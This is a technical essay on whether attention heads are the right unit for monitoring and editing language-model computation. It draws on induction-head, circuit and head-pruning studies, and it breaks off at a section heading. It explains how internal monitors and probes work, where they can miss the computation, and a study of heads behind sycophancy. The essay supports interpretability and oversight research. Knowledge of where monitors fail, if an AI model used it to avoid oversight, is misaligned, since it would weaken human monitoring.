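# Are attention heads the right unit for monitoring and intervening on model cognition?

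## What an attention head is, and what would make it the right unit

An attention head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. Researchers have long studied heads one at a time, looking at which words a head links, switching it off, and recording what changes. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many kinds of head, including "retrieval heads", "subword merge heads" and "negative heads". The best known is probably the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Researchers still study individual heads, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive viewer for inspecting them in large models.

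Safety researchers have a practical reason to care whether attention heads are a good way to divide up a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour and changing the mechanisms responsible. The paper calls a model's internal processing "cognition", which here means only the computation between input and output. If a head is a real working part of that computation, monitoring or editing the right few heads should achieve much of what these aims require. If it is only a convenient division, a monitor on one head may miss most of the relevant computation, and an edit to that head may break unrelated functions.

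### Inside one attention layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is a running sum of the initial vector and all the layer outputs so far. Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process information at a single position (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one.

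*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the mechanism its attention heads use. A head uses learned weight matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. Very roughly, the query specifies what to look for, the key is what the query is matched against, and the value is what to copy if the match succeeds. To find how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each of those two vectors. It divides because vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, and very large scores make training stall. The softmax function then exponentiates each of token $i$'s scores and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. In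 a model that writes text from left to right, a mask removes later tokens before the softmax, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

The resulting grid of weights, one row per token, is the head's attention pattern, $A_h$. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, the whole layer is

$$\text{output} = \sum_h A_h X W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad A_h = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_Q^h (X W_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

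Here $X W_V^h$ gives the values, $A_h$ mixes them across tokens, and the output matrix $W_O^h$ converts the mixture back to the width of the residual stream.

As a small example, suppose three tokens have the vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and two heads have queries, keys and values that are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 1. To work out the layer's output at C, suppose also that C's query is 1 in both heads, so the scores equal the keys. Scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 then give weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because $e^{2.08}$ is about 8 and $e^0$ is 1.

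| | Scores for A, B, C | Attention weights | Values | Weighted sum | Output matrix | Written at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.08, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 5, 0, 0 | 4 | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 4) |
| Head 2 | 0, 2.08, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 5, −5) |

The two contributions add up to (4, 5, −1), so C's stream goes from (0, 0, 1) to (4, 5, 0). In the third slot, the heads contribute 4 and −5, which nearly cancel. Later layers receive only the total of −1, which infinitely many other pairs would also produce. A later proof with toy models uses this to show that a layer's output does not determine what each head contributed.

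Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step in a different form, which runs faster on a chip. They stacked the heads' results side by side, here (4, 5), and multiplied the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that slicing that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a plain sum, which is easier to think with. In the example, the blocks are the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and 4 times the first plus 5 times the second is (4, 5, −1) again.

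Elhage and colleagues also regrouped each head's four matrices into two pairs. The product $W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$ is the QK circuit, which determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The product $W_V^h W_O^h$ is the OV circuit, which determines what information the head copies from those tokens and how it writes that information to the residual stream. Researchers can study the two separately because the head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed.

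Elhage and colleagues noticed a drawback of this split in one-layer models. Suppose a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay", but neither can represent the three-way combination. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Even in a tiny model, one head can hold several word patterns that interfere with each other.

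### A boundary that engineers drew

The attention head is a plausible unit because it is modular and narrow. Each head has its own softmax, so giving more attention to one token leaves less for the others in that head, but doesn't affect how other heads in the layer distribute theirs. Each head's output is then added to the residual stream as a separate term, which an analyst can delete while the rest of the layer runs as before. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give this modularity as the reason systematic causal tests are possible. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head usually has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

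Models also have relatively few attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads (*SPHERICAL KV*, 2026), or 1,024 in total, which is few enough to test them all in an afternoon.

But all of this describes the architecture, which was fixed before training started. Vaswani and colleagues wanted several heads because a single one averages over everything it attends to, which blurs different kinds of information together. They used 8 heads of size 64 after trying 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 with the same amount of computation. A single head did worst on their translation test, and 8 and 16 tied for best. They didn't choose eight heads to match eight functions found inside a trained network.

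The engineering motive is even clearer in current designs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its 688-billion-parameter model has 64 heads mainly so that it can run efficiently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads have separate queries but share 8 sets of keys and values, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 64 heads share 8 sets. Each group of four heads in Llama therefore matches against the same keys and copies from the same values, so it isn't obvious whether to count the group as four units or as one unit with four settings.

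Some recent models drop the features that made the boundary around a head look natural. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 96 attention heads, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and only 24 of a more conventional type. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the 69 layers as using linear attention, which carries a fixed-size memory along the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens through a softmax. Kimi K3 also replaces the plain running sum between layers with a mechanism that lets a layer select among the outputs of earlier ones. Arguments that rely on each head having its own softmax and adding a separate term to the sum therefore need to be rechecked for this model.

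### How heads and jobs can fail to line up

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated jobs, such as copying surnames in news stories and matching brackets in computer code. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units researchers use for causal analysis, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) judge that heads are "almost always polysemantic". If so, watching a head on one kind of text will not reveal what else it does.

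In distributed computation, conversely, several heads jointly carry out one computation. For example, two heads might each supply part of the evidence about whom a pronoun refers to, but neither part would be enough alone.

People often confuse spreading one computation over several heads with attention superposition, in which a layer performs more attention computations than it has heads by spreading them over shared heads. Three computations on two heads would be superposition, but a single computation can be spread over two heads even in a layer with heads to spare. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, are right to insist on this distinction, because a shortage of heads would explain superposition but cannot explain why a layer with plenty of heads still spreads out a single computation.

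*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives three possible explanations for a head that makes no sense to an observer. The head may be polysemantic, it may be one piece of a distributed circuit, or the analyst may have divided up the model in the wrong way. It is hard to tell which explanation applies in ordinary language models, because nobody knows the true computation in advance.

Researchers mostly study the problem with two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, in which they replace a component's output during a run and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which for head 2 in the example above would leave C at (4, 0, 5) instead of (4, 5, 0). Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, which lowers the risk that later layers receive inputs that never occur in normal use.

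Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a chosen second input. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one name, copies a single head's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer switches. If it does, that head carries information that differs between the prompts. In both methods, the effect is the model's normal score minus its score with the replacement.

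A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. It does not replace any activations. A good probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that limiting the sum to a few directions makes each one stand for one recognisable thing.

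### What the unit is for, and what else could serve

To monitor a model, software copies activations from a chosen place while the model runs and feeds them to a probe or a simpler score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer, log it or call in a human. Intervening means changing the computation, for example by multiplying a head's output by zero or two, adding a vector to the residual stream, or permanently changing weights. Kadem and Zheng count the suppression of toxic output through selected heads among the method's successes. Monitoring requires a signal that stays readable on unanticipated inputs, while intervening requires a place that causes the behaviour and preferably affects little else.

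Other units could also be used for monitoring and intervention. The largest is the whole layer. A model has few layers, so even slow methods are practical, but Mueller and colleagues note that a layer has many causal roles and that changing one often has side effects beyond the target. The smallest is the neuron, a single number in an activation vector. Researchers can examine every neuron, but neurons are polysemantic too.

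A residual-stream direction is a weighted combination of many such numbers, and it can correspond to a concept even when no single neuron does. There are infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one requires labelled examples or an optimisation procedure.

A learned feature is a unit from a trained dictionary, such as an SAE's. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a version for attention that replaces the original layer with thousands of tiny heads, each with a one-dimensional output. Each tiny head captures something that had been part of one ordinary head or spread across several. But learned features may leave out too much. Sharkey and colleagues recount that when researchers inserted a 16-million-entry dictionary into GPT-4, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

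The newest alternative to the attention head is the parameter component, a piece of the model's weights rather than its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues extracted these components from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found that those in the attention layers typically span several heads. That model is very small, so it is too early to expect the same result in models large enough for monitoring to matter.

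Heads have one advantage over most of this list because they are already part of the model. A fair comparison has to count the training runs and labelled data that the alternatives need.

### Four tests for a unit

"Is the head the right unit?" bundles together several questions that can have different answers. It helps to ask for four things.

1. One head does one job. A polysemantic head fails.
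2. One job sits in one head. Distributed computation fails this, however tidy each head may look by itself.
3. Changing the head has a predictable, contained effect. The target behaviour should move by about the expected amount and other behaviour should stay put.
4. The head beats other units at equal cost for the purpose at hand. The answer may be yes for a monitor and no for an edit.

Calling heads real functional parts of a model requires meeting the first three criteria together. The weaker claim, that a head is a useful place to read or intervene, needs only the comparison with rival units, as long as one names the purpose. People often infer the stronger claim from the weaker one, usually because a probe on some head worked well.

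A variation on the earlier example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose an MLP layer detects that token A names a poison and writes this information to A's residual stream. Head 1 attends to A and copies the information to C. A probe on head 1's output will pick it up cleanly, and head 1 may well be the best place in the model for a monitor. But the MLP layer detected the poison earlier, and any refusal is computed later, so head 1 does neither. If three other heads copy the same information, deleting head 1 may change nothing.

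Something similar happens in trained models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three modes of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and finds that all three run through largely the same heads. One mode, abbreviated PA, also has some dedicated heads. Another, SI, has none, yet its trace in the residual stream is the most compact of the three, and injecting its few strongest directions restores nearly all of the behaviour. An engineer who wanted to detect or steer SI would do better to use those directions than to look for a dedicated head.

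## What case studies of individual heads have found

The best evidence that heads are real parts of a model comes from detailed studies of what a single head, or a small group of heads, does. The classic example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues first found in tiny two-layer models.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the name "Marlow Quint" and the word "Marlow" appears again some pages later. "Quint" will probably come next, and two heads in different layers can together predict it. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it. At "Quint", it adds to the residual stream the information that the previous token was "Marlow". The second, an induction head, is in a later layer. At the second "Marlow", its query matches keys that carry this information, so it attends to "Quint", and its OV circuit copies "Quint" into the prediction.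 This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads strictly, by their behavior on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. On the second pass, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's score as the next prediction (copying). The researchers then switched heads off in small models and measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. In the models with only attention layers, almost all of the improvement came from induction heads.

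A one-layer model can't chain two heads, and it lacks the sudden gain in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each token's key could blend with the key of the token before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the gain too. This is very good causal evidence for a named type of head, but it covers only small models. For their large models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations.

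Some induction heads do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passes the random-token test also helps with translation. When a German sentence follows its French and English versions, the head attends to the words in those versions that correspond to the next German word. Another head, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stands for a category, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

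Luger and colleagues, who built the HeadVis viewer at Anthropic, found a similar head in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 and traced its flexibility to the matching step. The head does induction on rhyme. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it. Its QK circuit, which does the matching, pairs a learned feature for the "ea" sound with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit copies just as a literal induction head's does. Literal copying, translation and rhyme can therefore reasonably be described as one job with a stricter or looser idea of a match. On that description, induction heads come close to passing the first test for a unit, that one head does one job. They fail the second test, that one job sits in one head, because induction normally takes at least two heads.

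### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to find every head involved in one behaviour. They studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on a task they called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers measured how strongly it favours the right name by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56.

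They worked backwards from the answer with path patching, a refinement of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a Mary-and-John sentence, and on a copy with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
2. Take one head's output from the three-name run and insert it into the original run, but only along the direct route to a chosen target, such as the final scores. Effects that pass through other heads on the way don't count.
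3. Recompute everything after the target and see how far the logit difference falls.
4. Make the heads with the largest effect the new target, and repeat.

The researchers first identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that attend strongly from the last word of the prompt to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV circuit alone. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers named these heads name movers, then looked for what steers them towards Mary and away from John. They continued back through the model in this way and found seven classes of heads in total.

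| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
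| Name movers | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads have an unusual role in this circuit. Their output marks the position of the first "John" rather than predicting what follows it. When the researchers altered this position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell almost as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position barely affected the logit difference.

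Two results support the circuit as a whole. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model uses repetition to identify the name to avoid, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it. An extra sentence about Mary did raise the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

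Patching only reveals what differs between the two runs, however. The three-name sentences have the same grammar and also contain names, so a head that recognises names or parses the sentence would have gone unnoticed. The researchers also left the MLP layers alone, although the model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The list of 26 heads evidently misses something important too, because the circuit failed the researchers' own test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. A search for sets of heads that would expose a mismatch found some where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

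The circuit also uses many heads for such a small task: 26 of the model's 144, or 18%, to choose between two names. Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% of the model, but they counted each head separately at each word position. Every class in the table has at least two heads, so no head does any of these jobs alone. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them don't attend to either name.

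### Named heads on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues looked at where heads are active across a broad sample of text, rather than starting from a task and learning what a head does for it. The heads they studied included some that earlier Anthropic studies had named based on narrow tasks.

One early-layer head was known for computing the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also does two other things on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It often does the same with the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret". When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the three behaviours formed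 separate clusters.

This head clearly fails the first test. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write the result of each job in a different direction, and later layers may be able to tell them apart easily. (Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether superposition is also involved.) But a monitor that treated any activity in this head as line counting would also go off on dates and long words. When the researchers tested the job with years by trying one year after another, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its features had shown.

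The answer-selection head is harder to judge, but there is decent evidence that it does one broad job. An earlier study named it for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest activations on ordinary text involve multiple choice. Luger and colleagues traced it through several other kinds of text, including sentiment labelling and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the OV circuit copied whatever the head attended to, and the QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a place where it was about to produce such content. The features for "relevant" differed between cases and pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights brought them close together.

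The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single job, though they aren't fully convinced. They have no description of the job precise enough to check against new examples. A vague description makes the first test easy to pass. For example, "finds the relevant text and copies it" would also fit induction heads and name movers.

Luger and colleagues associate one head with "same-set suppression", meaning that it attends between places but tends to avoid pairs that belong together. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the five is foreign. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. The head's weights are consistent with this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17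 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). Applying the head's query and key weights changes this to −0.47, while the figure for cities elsewhere is close to zero.

On natural text the pattern is much less clear. The head is active in some passages that have nothing to do with places, and in others it links places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Something like the rule still applied, but it could not be seen from the words the head linked. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

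Some researchers conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. There are hints of this in GPT-2 Small as well. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how the model continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Three heads mattered for all three tasks. Head 4 in layer 4 links members of a sequence when they appear in order, head 11 in layer 7 passes the information to the last token, and head 1 in layer 9 attends to the latest member. Removing any one of them from the circuit reduced performance by 28% to 73%, depending on the task.

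Here the wider job is easy to name, since months and numbers both involve counting. But removing head 1 in layer 0, which Wang and colleagues had listed as a duplicate-token head, also reduced performance by 44% to 79%. The counting prompts repeat phrases such as "was born in", so this head may do the same job in both circuits, but the drop in performance doesn't show whether it does.

### How far circuits differ between tasks

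If heads had specific functions, circuits for unrelated tasks should contain different heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and MLP layer with a fast approximation to activation patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons, and used two scoring methods throughout.

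| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 89% and 78% | 4% and 5% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, compared with losing another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

*Each cell gives the results of the two scoring methods.*

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are therefore consistent but barely specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, but removing some other task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own.

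MLP layers account for much of this result, so it is weaker evidence against heads than it looks. Of the 17 components that belong to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B under one scoring method, 14 are MLP layers and only three are heads, even though MLP layers make up about 4% of the model's components. One of the three heads is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whatever words matter for the task. Li and Subramani removed heads and MLP layers together, so their main experiment can't show how specific the heads are by themselves.

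Two other results are more direct evidence against task-specific heads. When the researchers removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, accuracy usually fell as much on other tasks as on the first task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%. The researchers also cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads. Those two tasks are similar, though, so the overlap might reflect a shared method.

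The list of heads reported as the circuit for a behaviour may depend more on the scoring method than on the behaviour. Li and Subramani compared circuits found by two scoring methods, measuring overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

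Even a single method produces different circuits from run to run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task, using five models from the Pythia family of small open models. They varied only how common the tokens were and drew new examples each time. The average overlap between two circuits' connections ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model. Yet a circuit extracted from one set of examples did just as well on another set with equally common tokens.

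The stable part of these circuits contained the familiar previous-token and induction heads. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, 25 of the 384 heads showed the induction pattern, and all 25 were in the stable part. Induction keeps appearing in independent runs, which is strong evidence that it is a real mechanism, but because so many heads show the same pattern, the result is poor support for treating any one induction head as the unit.

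Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that describing a circuit as a set of whole components makes it look better than it is. When they kept only the selected connections between components, the part of the circuit common to every condition reached an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model. When they kept all the outgoing connections of the same components, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. A list of the right heads can therefore appear to explain a behaviour while leaving out much of how the heads interact.

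### Which heads get written up

Published case studies are not a random sample of heads. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has an algorithm that people can understand. HeadVis helps users find heads at the extremes of some measurement, because those are often the interpretable ones. Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head because its three functions were so easy to separate.

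GPT-2 Small allows a rough check, because researchers have studied its 144 heads for years. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) ranked all of them on ordinary web text, without choosing a task, by how far each head's average output departed from what the types of token present would predict, regardless of order. The top twenty included three induction heads, five name movers or backups, and five heads that carry information about position. The researchers loosely labelled four more "content movers" and had no confident account of the last three.

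The well-known heads rank highly even when nobody is looking for them, so they are not just products of the tasks used to find them. But seven of the top twenty have a vague description or none, even though the model is one of the most closely studied. The descriptions of the content movers rest on a handful of examples each. For one of them, Adler and colleagues decoded the eight cases with the largest departures and found the document's topic every time, which is suggestive but a poor guide to the rest of the head's activity. Their ranking also favours heads whose output depends on context, and it places several duplicate-token and previous-token heads near the bottom because they behave so regularly.

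None of these studies sampled heads at random, so they don't show what share of heads pass the first test. The share is probably lower than the case studies suggest. The same selection makes the failures on the second test stronger evidence, because even the cleanest examples researchers could find, such as repeating a name or moving it to the end of a sentence, take several heads.

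## What pruning heads shows

Unlike case studies, which start with a head that looks interesting, pruning studies start with all the heads and measure how many a model can permanently do without. Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller or faster, so they judge the result by an overall score, such as translation quality or benchmark accuracy. The idea that a model's performance depends mostly on a few heads comes largely from two studies published in 2019.

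### Two studies from 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads in two trained models without retraining them. One model translated English into French and had 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

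The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English, and a decoder, which writes the French. When the researchers removed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those raised it. They also tried keeping only one head in a layer, chosen on separate data. This caused no significant loss for any layer of BERT or for half the layers of the translation model. But when they did this to the last layer through which the decoder attends to the encoder, the BLEU score fell by 13.6 points from 36.

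To prune across the whole model, Michel and colleagues gave each head a mask $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and ranked heads by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|,$$

which measures how fast the loss $L$ changes on a typical input $x$ as the head is turned down slightly. The absolute value matters because a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others would otherwise look useless. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

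Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to drop. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$, so that the layer computes $\sum_h g_h A_h X W_V^h W_O^h$, and added a penalty for every open gate. The natural penalty is the L0 norm, which is simply the number of gates that aren't zero. But a count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The researchers therefore made each gate random during training. They drew it from a distribution (the "Hard Concrete") that can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

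$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big).$$

For example, if three gates are open with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty is $1.5\lambda$. Training can lower the penalty by closing the gates whose heads contribute least to translation, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, which left an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

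Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Before pruning, they had labelled heads that attend to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, and a head that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. All of these functions were still present when 17 heads remained. The labelled heads were pruned last, which is still the best evidence from pruning that heads with a named function matter more than the rest.

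### Pruning in large decoder models

In current models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes the shared key-value head and all its query heads, so the unit it prunes is a group of heads.

Many of the easiest heads to remove are attention sinks, which attend to the start-of-text marker when nothing else is relevant. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned the heads that do this most. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 64.8% to 64.1%. These heads are concentrated in the deeper layers, which fits Liu and Liu's (2025) success with pruning only those layers in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*.

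Removing a head can even appear to make a model better. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed single heads in four models and tested the models on 500 mathematics problems. A small Qwen model specialised for mathematics did 16% better on counting and probability without one head in layer 15, but removing head 3 in the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

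The 16% is probably an overestimate. The researchers tried dozens of heads and reported the best one on the same problems they had used to find it. The 500 problems cover seven subjects, or about 70 each, so at least one head was likely to look harmful by chance. Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained a system to choose which head to remove for each question, then tested it on new questions, where it beat both random choices of head and ordinary repeated sampling. But they counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right, so the score could rise because the answers were more varied, not only because the reasoning was better. If the best head to remove depends on the question, the result also gives little reason to remove any head permanently.

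In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced heads instead of deleting them. They wanted to make Qwen3-1.7B more efficient on long texts by giving most of its 448 heads linear attention, which uses a fixed-size memory, and keeping full attention only where it was needed. They used activation patching to measure how much each head mattered for retrieving a fact hidden in a long text. By this measure, 29 heads were critical and 407 were replaceable, and most layers contained some of each.

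The researchers kept full attention for the top quarter of heads, ranked by their importance for retrieval and general ability, and retrained the model. It then found a single hidden fact 99% of the time, compared with 59% when they picked the same number of heads at random from the whole model. In the original model, knocking out about 1% of heads from the top of the ranking wrecked retrieval, while knocking out as many random heads had little effect. The head is a useful unit for the narrow purpose of allocating computation.

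### Two readings of the same result

The same pruning score can fit two readings, that a few heads perform a function or that many heads perform it redundantly. Some researchers cite these results as proof of the first, and others as proof of the second. Suppose a layer with ten heads does just as well after nine are removed. One head may have done the job all along while the other nine contributed nothing, or all ten may have done it and any one is enough. Disabling that job in the original model would require removing one head in the first case and all ten in the second.

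Removing particular heads helps to tell these cases apart. The HydraHead knockouts favour concentration, at least for retrieval. The contrast between Michel and colleagues' single and joint removals suggests instead that the work is spread across heads. The whole translation model could lose only a fifth of its heads together, but if nearly all of the encoder's heads were idle, it should have been able to lose all of those at once. Overlapping functions would explain this, but so would many small contributions. For example, 88 losses of 0.05 BLEU, each too small to detect, would add up to 4.4 BLEU.

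How models distribute their attention also fits neither extreme. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, a third of the heads carry half of the attention that doesn't go to a sink. That is uneven, but a third of 1,024 heads is hardly a few. For the median head, the operation that best describes its attention accounts for less than a quarter of it, which is bad news for the idea that one head does one job. (Attention weights don't measure a head's effect on the output, so this is only indirect evidence.)

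Retraining also makes pruning results harder to interpret. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, and some functions moved as heads were removed. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. A surviving head may therefore perform functions it acquired during pruning, so its importance in the pruned model is little evidence of what it did in the original. They froze the decoder to prevent functions from migrating there, but functions could still move within the encoder.

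Models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the same sparse layouts did worse than the pruned versions, by 0.5 BLEU for the smallest one on news text. Spare heads apparently help during training even if the finished model can work without them. Michel and colleagues froze the weights, so the remaining heads could not adapt through retraining, but later components can still compensate for removed heads within a single forward pass.

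### What an average score hides

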